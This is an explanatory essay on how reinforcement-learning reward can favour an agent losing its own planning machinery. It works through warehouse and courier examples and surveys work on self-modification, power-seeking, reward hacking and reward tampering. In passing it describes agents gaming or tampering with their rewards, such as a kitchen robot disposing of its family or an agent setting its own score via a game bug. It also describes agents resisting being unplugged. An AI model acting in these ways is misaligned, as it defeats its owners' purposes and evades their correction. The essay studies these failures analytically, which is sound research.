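# When Reward Favours the Loss of an Agent's Own Planning and Search

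## Reward, policies and planning machinery

Rewarded capability loss occurs when a lasting reduction in what an agent could do raises its expected reward. The idea belongs to the theory of reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a system can learn to act well from a numerical score, called the reward. An agent that maximises reward usually benefits from becoming more capable, but in some tasks the highest reward goes to an agent that has given up part of the machinery it uses to plan, search or learn.

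### Reward and return

At each step, an agent acts, its environment changes, and the agent receives an observation of the result. The task also assigns a number to what happened, called the reward, though the term does not imply that the agent enjoys anything. A chess program might receive 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, while a delivery robot might gain a point per parcel and lose a fraction of a point per minute on the road.

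The reward for a single step is a poor guide to action, since good moves often pay off late. Reinforcement learning therefore works with the return, a total of all rewards from now on in which later rewards count for less. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + γ³rₜ₊₃ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9 and rewards of 1, 0 and 10 over three steps, the return is 1 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 9.1. Outcomes usually depend partly on chance, so an agent can at best aim for a high expected return, which is the average return over the possible outcomes. A reward maximiser is an agent that someone built, or some process selected, to make the expected return as large as possible.

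Discounting keeps the total finite when the interaction has no end and favours speed. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts. Murphy also reads 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step, so at γ = 0.95 an agent can expect it to last about 20 steps.

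The choice of γ strongly affects the value of anything that becomes useful only later. A reward 100 steps away keeps about 37 per cent of its weight at γ = 0.99, but only 0.6 per cent at γ = 0.95. A skill that first becomes useful 100 steps ahead adds correspondingly little to the return, and one that becomes useful only after the task has ended adds nothing.

### Policies and the algorithms that train them

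A policy is the rule that gives the agent's action for each situation. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) uses a general version, in which the rule takes the whole history of actions and observations so far and gives the next action. A policy may be a table with one line per situation, a neural network whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers (its parameters), or a program that runs a long search before every move. The definition covers only inputs and outputs, so if two of these give the same action for every possible history, they are the same policy, whatever goes on inside them.

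Engineers sometimes write policies by hand, but more often a training algorithm produces them. In Murphy's general scheme, the policy picks an action at every step, while a learning algorithm uses the observations, actions and rewards to adjust the policy's parameters on a slower time scale. The two are easy to confuse because people say that "the agent" maximises reward without saying which one they mean. The algorithm uses reward to change the policy. Once training has stopped, the policy may run for years without any reward signal.

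*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues from this gap, using the example of a human who trains an AI system to tidy up by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in the can. Each press strengthens the computations that led to it, and those computations were about trash, so the training need not produce a system that aims at having the button pressed. Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that would reliably choose reward without the finished task over the finished task without reward, and expects that trained agents will mostly not be reward optimizers. Turner argues that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures that aim at it, in reply to the objection that training selects for high reward and so should produce agents that seek it.

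Turner later narrowed the essay to algorithms that adjust a policy directly, without learning a model of the environment. Even there the conclusion is open to dispute, because a policy trained this way can contain a reward-seeking procedure of its own. For example, a network might have to choose between two levers, only one of which gives a reward. If the network has no input, training can at most fix it on the rewarded lever, and it will keep pulling that lever after the rewards swap. If it instead receives a record of its recent pulls and rewards, and the rewards swap often during training, it can learn to switch levers after a few failures, with no further change to its parameters. The trained policy then contains a small learner, which an agent could also lose.

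Which account of trained agents' goals is correct matters little for rewarded capability loss. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) point out in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* that the rival accounts share a justification, namely that an AI system with any of the proposed motivations would behave in ways that score well in training. Training acts on behaviour, so it can favour a policy that doesn't represent reward at all. The term "reward maximiser" has to cover that policy as well as an agent that explicitly calculates its expected return.

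### Planning and stored responses

Suppose a courier drives from a depot to the same hospital every morning. On the first day, the courier traces a few possible routes on a map, estimates how long each would take and picks the quickest. This is planning, which means generating possible actions, predicting their results and comparing them. The part of an agent that does this is its planner, or its planning and search machinery. A few weeks later, the courier turns left at the church without thinking about it. The turn has become a stored response, an action or rule that the agent produces without planning. Habits, rules of thumb and entries in a table are all stored responses.

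Following memorised turns to a hospital is usually quicker than planning a route from a map, because there is nothing to work out. But if the hospital moves, the memorised turns still lead to the old address, while a courier with a map can set off for the new one at once. Murphy notes the same trade-off in machines. Planning at the moment of decision can be slow, and one remedy is to run the planner in the background, where it generates imaginary experience to train a policy that reacts without planning. The policy then stores the results of the planning.

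Stored responses can also be more flexible than the word "habit" suggests. In another of Murphy's examples, an agent makes two moves, each either up or down. Going down first leads to a reward of 20 whatever the agent does next. Going up first leads, with equal chance, to one of two places. The agent must then go up in one place, or down in the other, to get 30, and the wrong move gets nothing. An agent that has to fix both moves in advance can expect only 15 from starting with up, so it does best to start with down. An agent that can see where it has landed before its second move can get 30 every time by starting with up.

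Planning is one way to discover this policy. Once it is known, a table with three entries (up at the start, up in one place, down in the other) gets exactly as much reward as a planner that works out each move afresh. The planner does better only where a table entry is wrong or missing.

It can be hard to tell from outside whether a policy plans. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess, Go and shogi at expert level, has a search routine that engineers can find in its code and could switch off. Other systems plan without any such routine. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a careless push can make the level unsolvable. The network had no explicit model of how the puzzle works, and it was trained in a way usually associated with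 reacting rather than planning. They counted it as a planner only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted under their influence.

Bush and colleagues looked for plans by training simple classifiers on the network's internal activity. For each square of the board, the classifiers predicted whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. They did far better than similar classifiers that saw only the board, which suggests that the network itself held the information. The predicted directions tended to form paths from boxes to targets. In some levels, the network first formed a plan for an obvious but unworkable route, then replaced it with a longer one. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker than the rest because it consists of examples like these. The strongest evidence is that the researchers could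 alter the plan inside the network and steer the agent into carrying out the altered version.

This result comes from one kind of network on one puzzle, but it shows that a planner need not be a separate component. It can be spread through a policy's parameters, so a system can lose it as those parameters gradually change, without any deleted code that would reveal the loss.

### Capability and performance

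An agent's performance is how well it does its present task, and its capability is the range of tasks it could do well if given them. The courier example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose the employer awards one point for every minute under an hour, the drive takes 20 minutes, working out the route takes another five, and the town has 100 addresses.

| The courier | Minutes per run | Reward per run | Addresses the courier could find |
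|---|---|---|---|
| plans the route every morning | 25 | 35 | 100 |
| drives from memory and can still plan | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| drives from memory and can no longer plan | 20 | 40 | 1 |

A courier who stops planning every morning and knows only one route gains five points a run but can no longer reach 99 other addresses. The pay slip shows only the gain, so the employer would have to send the courier somewhere else to discover the loss.

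A courier who drives from memory but can still plan earns the full 40 points and keeps all 100 addresses. The extra reward therefore comes entirely from not using the planner, and losing the planner adds nothing. Reward favours the loss itself only if keeping an unused planner reduces reward, or if the task rewards not having one.

### How a planner can disappear

An agent may bring about the change itself. Everitt and colleagues model this by splitting every action into an ordinary move in the world and a choice of the policy that will govern the next step. The agent modifies itself when it chooses a policy different from its current one. One of their examples is a humanoid robot that plugs itself into a computer terminal to patch its own code. An agent with that kind of access could install a successor that has no planner, and may do so if it can predict the results and expects a higher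 return.

A training or selection process can also remove a planner without the agent deciding to remove it. The training algorithm shifts the parameters towards whatever has earned more reward, so if versions of the policy that plan less earn more, planning fades. This can happen even if the policy can't access its own code or foresee what it would lose.

The boundary between these cases depends on what counts as the agent. Everitt and colleagues do not treat ordinary learning as self-modification. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of how good each action is, constantly changes its responses, but by their definition it follows one fixed policy, because that policy includes the learning rule and takes the whole history as input. If the agent includes its learning algorithm, a planner that has faded from the parameters may return when the tasks change, but if the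 agent is a finished network with frozen parameters, it has no training process left to rebuild the planner.

Expected return determines which policy is favoured, whether the agent or a training process makes the change. A wider range of available policies helps only to the extent that it increases return on the task. When does an agent without a planner earn the highest reward, even compared with an agent that has a planner but doesn't use it?

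## The argument that reward can favour losing capability

An agent without a planner can earn more than any agent that still has one, even one that leaves its planner idle. The argument for this has four premises:

1. The agent, or a process that trains or selects it, can bring about a state in which the planner is gone.
2. At least one such state earns more expected reward than every available state in which the agent keeps the planner.
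3. The agent or the process ranks states by expected reward alone.
4. Nothing in that reward counts capability that the agent never uses.

If all four premises hold, the agent or process will favour losing the planner. The last premise is logically redundant, because the comparison of expected rewards already includes everything the task rewards, but it explains how that comparison can favour losing something the agent's owner would have liked to keep.

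### How plausible the premises are

Engineers already build agents that can change their own components. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) lists prompts, code, tools, memories and update rules among the things current systems revise in response to feedback. Its classification of possible changes also includes modular planners.

An agent's ability to change its own code has limits. A robot with its planner on a read-only chip cannot delete it, and the Sokoban network that Bush and colleagues studied had no separate planning file. There is also a logical limit. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) models an agent with unlimited power to rewrite itself, but lets it switch only to policies that have names. A policy assigns an action to every history, so if every policy were also an available action, the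 set of policies would have to be larger than itself. But the argument requires only one reachable state without a planner, and training can reach one even if the agent has no access to its own code.

Reward favours losing the planner only if an agent without one earns more reward than both an agent that plans constantly and one that has a planner but doesn't use it. The courier who had forgotten how to plan earned no more than a courier who had a planner but didn't use it.

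An ideal reward maximiser ranks states by expected reward by definition, but real systems may not. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) distinguishes the claim that something would help achieve a goal from the claim that agents will pursue it, and points out that agents have several goals and will not always sacrifice the others to one. The paper is about whether AI systems will seek power over people, but the same distinction applies here. A robot that would gain reward by deleting its planner might also have learned to leave its own code alone, and training may never find the policy that earns the most reward.

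The premise about unused capability is true of most ordinary rewards, which depend on things like parcels delivered or games won. However, these rewards can still give an idle capability value indirectly. If the agent may need its planner later in the same task, the reward it would earn by using the planner then is already part of its current expected return. This is the planner's option value. It protects the planner only if the need arises within the task, and early enough that discounting leaves the later reward some weight.

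Wang and colleagues analyse a case in which the test for accepting a change leaves out a capability altogether. Their agent modifies itself whenever it can prove that the change immediately raises its utility (its own measure of success). In their example, the agent uses a polynomial formula to sort points on a line into two classes, and raises the degree of the polynomial whenever this increases its utility on the limited data it has. More flexible formulas can fit almost any pattern, including noise, so a good fit to the same data becomes a less reliable guide to new cases as the degree rises. Wang and colleagues proved that such an agent keeps a general guarantee of being able to learn from limited data if, and only if, there is a limit on the flexibility of all the formulas it could reach.

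*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies this result to human oversight and warns that feedback becomes "toothless" once an agent has optimised itself into a state where it can no longer learn from correction. But the agents in this result lose the ability to learn because they add machinery, and they consider only immediate utility. A far-sighted agent would also count the utility it would later lose by learning badly, so the result doesn't show that a reward maximiser would make the same changes.

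### A worked example

Suppose a warehouse robot fetches one item per step and discounts future reward by a factor of 0.9. If it plans its route each time, it earns 1 for the item and pays 0.3 for the time and power that planning takes, which leaves 0.7. It also has a stored rule, "follow the main aisle", which is slower on some trips and earns 0.8 but costs nothing to apply. A constant reward per step, continued indefinitely, has a total value of that reward divided by 1 − 0.9, so:

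Planning at every step: 0.7 / 0.1 = 7

Following the stored rule: 0.8 / 0.1 = 8

If nothing ever changes, the robot does better with the rule. But suppose that after each step there is a chance q that the owner rearranges the shelves, after which the rule earns nothing. A robot that plans can find the new routes, so planning is still worth 7. A robot that has deleted its planner has no way to recover. Its expected return, R, is 0.8 now plus the discounted value of being in the same position at the next step, provided the shelves haven't moved:

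R = 0.8 + 0.9(1 − q)R

R = 0.8 / (0.1 + 0.9q)

This exceeds 7 only if 6.3q is less than 0.1, so q must be below about 1.6 per cent. At that rate the shelves move once every 63 steps on average. If they move more often, a robot that plans at every step does better than one that no longer plans, even after the penalty for planning is deducted.

The limit depends heavily on how much the robot discounts the future. At a discount factor of 0.99, constant planning is worth 70, and removing the planner is worth more only if q is below about 0.14 per cent, or one change in roughly 700 steps. A robot that gives more weight to future reward loses more if it is left with a useless rule. At a discount factor of 0, the robot would drop its planner however likely a change was, because only the current step's reward counts.

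### Disuse against removal

The robot could follow the stored rule for as long as it works and keep the planner switched off until the shelves move, like the courier who drives from memory but can still plan. It would then earn 0.8 per step without losing any capability.

Keeping an idle planner may still cost something, such as the memory it occupies. Call this upkeep u per step, and suppose that the robot notices at once when the shelves move and starts planning again, which is worth 7 (the 0.3 that it then pays per step includes any upkeep). The expected return from idling, I, is:

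I = 0.8 − u + 0.9[(1 − q)I + 7q]

I = (0.8 − u + 6.3q) / (0.1 + 0.9q)

The formula for removal has the same denominator but a numerator of only 0.8, so removal is better than idling only if u is greater than 6.3q. Here 6.3 is the value of being able to plan, 7, discounted by one step, and 6.3q is the robot's average gain per step from having the planner available in case of a change. At q = 1 per cent, the robot should delete the planner if upkeep is above 0.063 and keep it if upkeep is lower.

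| Chance of change per step | Plan at every step | Remove the planner | Keep it idle, no upkeep | Keep it idle, upkeep 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.00 | 8.00 | 8.00 | 7.50 |
| 0.5% | 7.00 | 7.66 | 7.96 | 7.48 |
| 1% | 7.00 | 7.34 | 7.92 | 7.46 |
| 5% | 7.00 | 5.52 | 7.69 | 7.34 |

With no upkeep, removal never earns more than the best alternative, and it earns as much only if the shelves are certain never to move. With an upkeep of 0.05, removal earns the most while q is below about 0.8 per cent. If upkeep is above 0.1, idling earns less than planning at every step, so planning at every step becomes the best alternative to removal and the limit of 1.6 per cent applies again.

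Two changes to the example would make removal more attractive. If the robot took five steps to notice that its rule had stopped working, and earned nothing in the meantime, the idle planner would be worth 3.7q per step instead of 6.3q. If the robot could reinstall the planner after a change by giving up a one-off amount of reward c, keeping the planner would only avoid that loss, and removal would increase reward once u exceeded 0.9cq. With c = 1 and a 1 per cent chance of change, an upkeep of 0.01 would be enough. But a robot that can easily restore its planner from a backup has hardly lost the capability. For lasting removal to increase reward, upkeep must be higher or the task more stable.

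### Where a strict gain can come from

The idle planner is a general objection to the argument and doesn't depend on these numbers. An agent with a planner could follow any rule that an agent without one follows. It would then make the same moves, and could still use the planner if needed. Removing the planner can earn strictly more reward only if having it reduces reward even when the agent isn't using it, the task rewards the removal itself, the agent cannot keep the planner from interfering, or others treat the agent differently because it has a planner.

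Upkeep includes storage, power and maintenance, and also the reward the agent could get by using the planner's resources for something else. If the robot's memory is full, deleting the planner might make room for 50 more stored routes, and the reward from those routes is then part of the planner's upkeep. Upkeep does not include the resources used to run the planner, which an agent can save by not planning. Research on the value of computation addresses those.

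A task can also reward the removal itself. In the example with no upkeep and a 1 per cent chance of change, keeping the planner adds 0.58 to the robot's expected return, so a single bonus of 0.6 for deleting it would make deletion the option with the higher expected return. The Simpleton Gambit, a thought experiment in which an agent can get high reward by making itself stupid, has this form. A large enough bonus can outweigh any amount of option value.

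Interference arises if the planner runs when it isn't needed. Suppose this happens on half of all steps, and the robot earns 0.7 instead of 0.8 on those steps. It then loses 0.05 per step on average, the same as it would with an upkeep of 0.05. A planner with a faulty map could do more damage by overriding a good rule with bad routes. In either case, removal is best only if the agent has no way to keep the planner idle that loses less reward, such as a reliable off switch.

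Finally, other people or machines may respond to the planner's presence. Warehouse workers might walk freely past a robot that can only follow the main aisle, but stop and wait for one that could leave the aisle at any moment. The robot then completes more trips without a planner, even if it would never have used one. This gain depends on what the workers believe, so hiding the planner would work as well as deleting it if they couldn't tell the difference.

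Formal models of self-modification often exclude most of these possibilities by assumption. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* assumes modification-independence, which means that the agent's utility function, its beliefs and the environment's actual responses depend only on what remains of the history once the record of self-modifications is removed. Under this assumption, nobody can reward the agent for deleting its planner or react to the deletion as such, and the environment can't reduce the agent's reward for keeping a part that doesn't affect its moves. An agent with an idle planner that copies the stored rule therefore never does worse than an agent with no planner. A proof of safe self-modification that relies on this assumption doesn't apply to an agent that loses reward by maintaining its own machinery or that deals with others who can inspect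 it.

### Omohundro's argument for self-improvement

Many researchers expect capable agents to protect their abilities, not lose them. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an influential argument for this in a 2008 conference talk (Omohundro 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*). He said that a system that makes its algorithms more efficient, or learns faster within its domain, gets "better performance forever". An improvement takes effort once and then helps at every later step, so a system with almost any goal has a reason to improve itself. It also has a reason to avoid damage. A chess robot cannot win games if someone has unplugged it, so it will try to stay plugged in, even though nobody gave it survival as a goal.

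Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, calls such tendencies drives, and says that systems will act on them "unless something explicitly contradicts them". The drive to self-improvement can reverse the conclusion of the warehouse example. Suppose nothing ever changes in the warehouse, but the robot can make its planner more efficient, reducing the reward it loses to planning from 0.3 to 0.1 per step. It would then earn 0.9 per step by planning, for a total of 9, and upgrading the planner would be better than deleting it if the upgrade reduced that total by less than 1. To show that removal is best, one has to compare it with the available improvements as well as with the current planner.

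But the argument applies only to improvements that help with the agent's goal. A chess robot gains from better chess search because its opponents keep setting it new problems. A robot that already has the best possible rule for a fixed warehouse gains nothing from better search, and Omohundro's account of efficiency then favours removing its planner. Under what Omohundro calls the resource balance principle, a system shifts resources between its parts until a little more would add the same expected utility in every part. If more resources for the planner would add nothing, and more memory for stored routes would add something, the system should keep moving memory from the planner to the routes, possibly until no planner is left.

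Omohundro also describes a drive to preserve goals, but this drive doesn't give an agent a reason to keep its planner either. A book-loving agent has good reason to resist a change that would make it want to burn books, because its future self would then work against its present goal. But the warehouse robot can delete its planner and still fetch items for the same reward.

Omohundro allows exceptions to goal preservation that resemble the sources of strict gain from removing a planner. A system might delete part of its utility function if storing that part takes significant space and the system doesn't expect to use it. This is a case of upkeep. A very poor system might accept payment to adopt a marketer's goals. A system in a conflict might add a desire for retribution to its goals and reveal it to deter an opponent, which works because others react to what the system is. Omohundro thought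 the storage case "probably not so likely" and treated the exceptions as odd cases. That may be right for goals, which can be short to write down. But a planner can take up far more memory and power, so upkeep matters more for machinery than for goals.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) later made the general idea more precise. It defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, measured by how well an agent could do from a given position, averaged over many possible reward functions. If the reward for each outcome is a random number between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2. A position that lets the agent choose between two lasting outcomes has a power of 2/3, because the better of two random draws is higher on average than one. The paper proves that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep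 options open.

"Most" allows exceptions, however. As Turner and colleagues note, if a reward function rewards only being in the dead end, the dead end is the best place to be. Their theory also concerns optimal policies, which make the best choice in every position without using any resources to find it. To apply the theory to a planner, one has to treat "has a planner" and "has no planner" as different positions, with fewer options available from the second. A bonus for deleting the planner, or a large enough penalty for maintaining it, then rewards being in the position with fewer options. People do not choose rewards at random, so counting all possible reward functions cannot show how often they set tasks like that.

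It may not even be clear which position has more options. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but doubts that the claim predicts much, because one cannot always rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its final goals. For example, a robot with a planner can do more in a warehouse that changes often, but a robot with room for 50 more stored routes may do more in one that stays the same.

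### The "reward is enough" hypothesis

A second argument for expecting capability is that the environment may require it. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward, so no one has to reward each ability separately. A squirrel that only tries to avoid hunger needs perception to find good nuts, planning to choose where to hide them, and memory to find them again. Similarly, an agent that gets 1 point for every round pebble it collects might, to do this very well, have to learn about tides, persuade people to help, and eventually found a pebble-collecting company.

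The hypothesis also depends on the agent and its environment. Silver and colleagues argue that a learning agent must ultimately develop any abilities that its environment "repeatedly" requires, provided it can keep adjusting its behaviour to earn more reward. They expect general intelligence from powerful learners in environments as complex as the natural world, where an agent may face more situations than anyone could store responses for in advance. They do not guarantee how quickly abilities will appear, and they accept that one could construct artificial environments in which learning fails.

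In the warehouse example, a richer environment corresponds to a higher q. If the shelves move once every 20 steps on average, a robot without a planner can expect a return of only 5.5, while one that keeps an idle planner can expect 7.7 with no upkeep, or 7.3 with an upkeep of 0.05. If the shelves never move, the robot no longer needs to plan once it has found a good rule, and the hypothesis does not imply that planning will survive. Silver and colleagues describe a similar need for stored responses in newborn gazelles, which may have to run from a lion before they have had a chance to learn how and so need that knowledge from birth. They add that the balance shifts towards learned knowledge as environments become richer and lives longer.

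*In Defense of Wrapper-Minds*, an online essay about the goals that training gives to agents, makes a similar distinction. It accepts that stored rules are often enough, and that some environments can be "solved", as a calculator solves arithmetic. But if an environment is too varied to be covered by any set of rules that fits in the agent's memory, the agent needs a way to generate new rules as it goes. Commenters disputed the essay's claim that such an agent would also aim at the reward itself, but one of them agreed that a capable agent needs to adapt to new situations.

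Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a more exact version of the claim that varied tasks demand internal machinery. They consider agents that can pursue many goals, each made up of a sequence of sub-goals. The number of sub-goals is the goal's depth, n. An agent's failure rate, δ, is the largest proportion by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible agent's. If an agent keeps within this failure rate on all goals up to depth n, where n is greater than 1, then anyone who can observe its choices can work out how its environment behaves. For an event with true probability P, the error in the estimate is at most

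√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For a 50 per cent event and a failure rate of 10 per cent, the error in the estimated probability is at most 0.24 for an agent that can handle goals of depth 11, and at most 0.07 at depth 101. The method gives the agent either-or goals. For example, a maintenance robot might be asked to either repair a machine or find an engineer. If it is good at its job, its choice shows which of the two is more likely to succeed, and enough such choices reveal the underlying probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment, and to less general agents.

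This limits how much an agent can lose while remaining good at many long tasks. The agent must keep a model of its environment, in the sense that its choices contain the model's information. But it doesn't need a planner that uses the model, since an enormous table of correct choices would also meet the theorem's conditions. The limit doesn't extend to agents with simpler tasks. Richens and colleagues also proved that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must achieve with its next action, its choices give no useful bounds on the environment's probabilities. Such an agent could do its job perfectly without a model. The warehouse robot looks further ahead than that, but it has only one kind of job, and the theorem doesn't require it to be good at others.

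An environment that starts out rich may not stay rich. Silver and colleagues say that a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness must develop perception, memory, language and social skills, for example to encourage young children to make less mess. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, replies that the robot could destroy everything that makes a mess, including the utensils, the pets and the family, and have a clean kitchen for good. Silver and colleagues suggest that a human might judge cleanliness by occasional inspection, and an inspector would presumably object. But if the reward did allow it, the robot would need considerable ability to empty the kitchen and very little afterwards. Emptying the kitchen would defeat the purpose of the reward without itself making the robot less capable, but it could remove the need that had made the robot's abilities worth maintaining.

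## Capability loss told apart from reward hacking and other failures

A kitchen robot that throws out the utensils and the family to keep the room clean has hacked its reward, because it scores well but leaves the people who wanted a clean kitchen worse off. A warehouse robot that deletes its planner is harder to classify, because it still fetches items as its owner asked. Whether it has hacked its reward depends on what else the owner wanted and on how one defines reward hacking.

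### The definition of hackability

Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. It compares two reward functions, usually a proxy that engineers use for training and a true reward that captures what they want. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected returns of a policy π under the two rewards. The pair is hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

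J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In words, switching from π to π′ raises one return and lowers the other. If no such switch exists, the pair is unhackable.

In their example, a household robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the reward counts only the attic, the pair of reward and owner's value is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more reward than cleaning the other two rooms (1 against 0) but is worth less to the owner (1 against 2). If the reward counts the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable even though the reward ignores the kitchen, because any change in which rooms the robot cleans that earns more reward leaves the owner at least as well off.

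That holds only for a robot that either cleans a room or doesn't. If the robot can also clean a room with some probability, the pair becomes hackable, because cleaning the attic half the time earns 0.5 and is worth 0.5, while cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 and is worth 1. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that if the set of policies includes every policy that can act at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. They also stress that a hackable pair need not lead to hacking, since training may never produce the harmful switch between policies.

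### One deletion, classified twice

When upkeep is 0.05 per step and the shelves have a 0.5 per cent chance of moving at each step, the warehouse robot's expected return is 7.66 if it deletes the planner, 7.48 if it keeps the planner idle, and 7.00 if it plans at every step.

Suppose first that the owner wants only to have items fetched at low running cost, and that the reward measures this correctly. The task reward and the true reward are then the same function, so no switch can raise one and lower the other. The robot still deletes its planner, so it loses a capability under a correct reward, without any reward hacking.

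Now suppose the owner also values being able to give the robot other work, at 0.1 per step for as long as the robot has a planner. With a discount factor of 0.9, this adds 1 in total. To the owner, the robot with an idle planner is now worth 8.48, and the robot without a planner is still worth 7.66. Deleting the planner instead of leaving it idle raises the task return by 0.18 and lowers the owner's return by 0.82, so the pair of rewards is hackable and the deletion counts as a hack. The same holds for any value above about 0.018 per step.

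The two cases differ only in what the owner wants. The set of available policies also matters. If the planner is on a read-only chip, every available policy keeps it and provides the same extra 1. The two rewards then rank the policies identically, so the pair is unhackable even though the owner cares about something the reward leaves out.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider unhackability too strict a standard for a good proxy, because hardly any realistic reward could meet it. Their definition starts from a base policy, which is an ordinary way of behaving that the designer has in mind. A reward is a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the situations the base policy reaches. For example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as people drive normally. Hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leads to a lower true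 return than the base policy's.

If the base policy is to plan at every step, the robot always has a planner, so the value the owner places on having one adds the same amount to the true reward at every step. Some trips still go better than others, but the task reward and the true reward are perfectly correlated. No one could ever tell from records of the robot's normal work that the task reward leaves something out.

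The definition by Laidlaw and colleagues is less strict about the deletion itself, which counts as reward hacking only if the robot without a planner is worse for the owner than the base policy. That happens only when the capability is worth more than about 0.066 per step. Between 0.018 and 0.066, the two definitions give different results, because the owner would have preferred an idle planner but still does better with no planner than with a robot that plans all the time.

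Neither definition measures how bad the result is. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) propose comparing what happens when an agent is deployed with what would have happened without it. By that standard, a robot that has lost its planner but still fetches items is beneficial, and the loss of the planner is a missed opportunity for the owner. The harm would come later, if the owner gave up other arrangements because the robot was supposed to replace them.

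### Is it a misspecified reward under another name?

An owner who regrets the loss of the planner must have wanted something that the reward did not cover, which is normally called a misspecified reward. Skalse and colleagues come close to this view when they discuss rewards for narrow tasks. They argue that if such a reward is treated as a proxy for a person's broader values, the pair will invariably be hackable, so a reward must either encode the broader values or risk being hacked. On this view, capability loss would be another symptom of misspecification, and the remedy would be to write a better reward.

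*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of test environments, also sorts failures by comparing the reward with what the designers want. Each environment has a visible reward and a performance function hidden from the agent. An environment poses a specification problem if the two differ and a robustness problem if they are the same, in which case the reward is right but the agent has trouble earning it.

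But this classification can depend on how performance is scored. In one of the environments, an agent on its way to a gold coin worth 50 can drink whisky for a reward of 5, after which most of its actions are random. Leike and colleagues made the reward identical to the hidden performance score, so they count this as a robustness problem, as does *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026). Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, used the same environment but subtracted the 5 points for whisky from the hidden score. The whisky still has the same effect on the agent, but the problem is now one of specification because the reward and the score differ.

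Calling every regretted loss a misspecification raises a similar difficulty. Suppose that this year the owner wants the robot only to fetch items, and next year decides that it should also guide visitors. The reward was correct when the robot deleted its planner. If every later regret proved that the owner had an unspoken wish for flexibility all along, hardly any reward could count as correct. Almost any two rewards that differ are hackable over the full set of policies, so calling the pair hackable does little to explain what went wrong.

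"Rewarded capability loss" describes a change in the agent, which an engineer can test for without first working out what the owner wanted. The term also highlights two practical problems.

Task scores give no warning of capability loss. In a typical case of reward hacking, someone watching the agent can see that something is wrong. Skalse and colleagues mention a boat in a racing game that circles to collect bonuses instead of following the course. The robot without a planner, by contrast, does good work until the shelves move. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe a related blind spot, in which a checker that looks only at final answers gives the same mark to a valid proof and a fabricated one. Even then, someone could find the error by reading the proof, whereas the robot's trip down the main aisle contains no error.

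Capability loss is also harder to correct than an ordinary reward hack. If a designer repairs the reward after an ordinary hack, an agent that still has its abilities can apply them to the corrected task, but an agent that has deleted its planner can't use it there. An extra reward of 0.02 per step for having a planner would have been enough to prevent the deletion, but adding it afterwards has no effect unless someone reinstalls the planner or retrains the robot. If the agent has also lost its learning mechanism, it can't rebuild the planner from its own experience either.

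This contrast has exceptions. Some hacks do permanent damage to the world, as in the emptied kitchen, and some lost abilities return after a little training. One event can also be both reward hacking and capability loss, because the first concerns how a reward relates to a purpose and the second concerns what the agent can still do. If the owner wanted the capability all along, the reward was misspecified, but correcting it will help robots trained later more than the one that has already lost the capability.

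### Reward tampering and wireheading

An agent might also interfere with the process that produces its reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues call this reward tampering in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). The term excludes cases where an agent merely exploits a badly chosen reward function. An agent can tamper with the reward function or its inputs. For example, a bug in some versions of a Super Mario game lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, and a capable agent could use the bug to set its own score.

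Many people call this wireheading, after experiments in which rats could press a button to stimulate the pleasure centre of their own brains through an electrode. The rats became addicted and neglected to eat and sleep. The online post *Clarifying wireheading terminology* uses the word more narrowly and separates four things:

- In specification gaming, also called reward hacking, the agent arranges the world so that an intact reward function gives a high value its creators did not intend.
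- In input tampering, the agent deceives the reward function, for example by interfering with a sensor.
- In function tampering, the agent changes the reward function.
- In wireheading, the agent changes the reward signal on its way to the learning algorithm.

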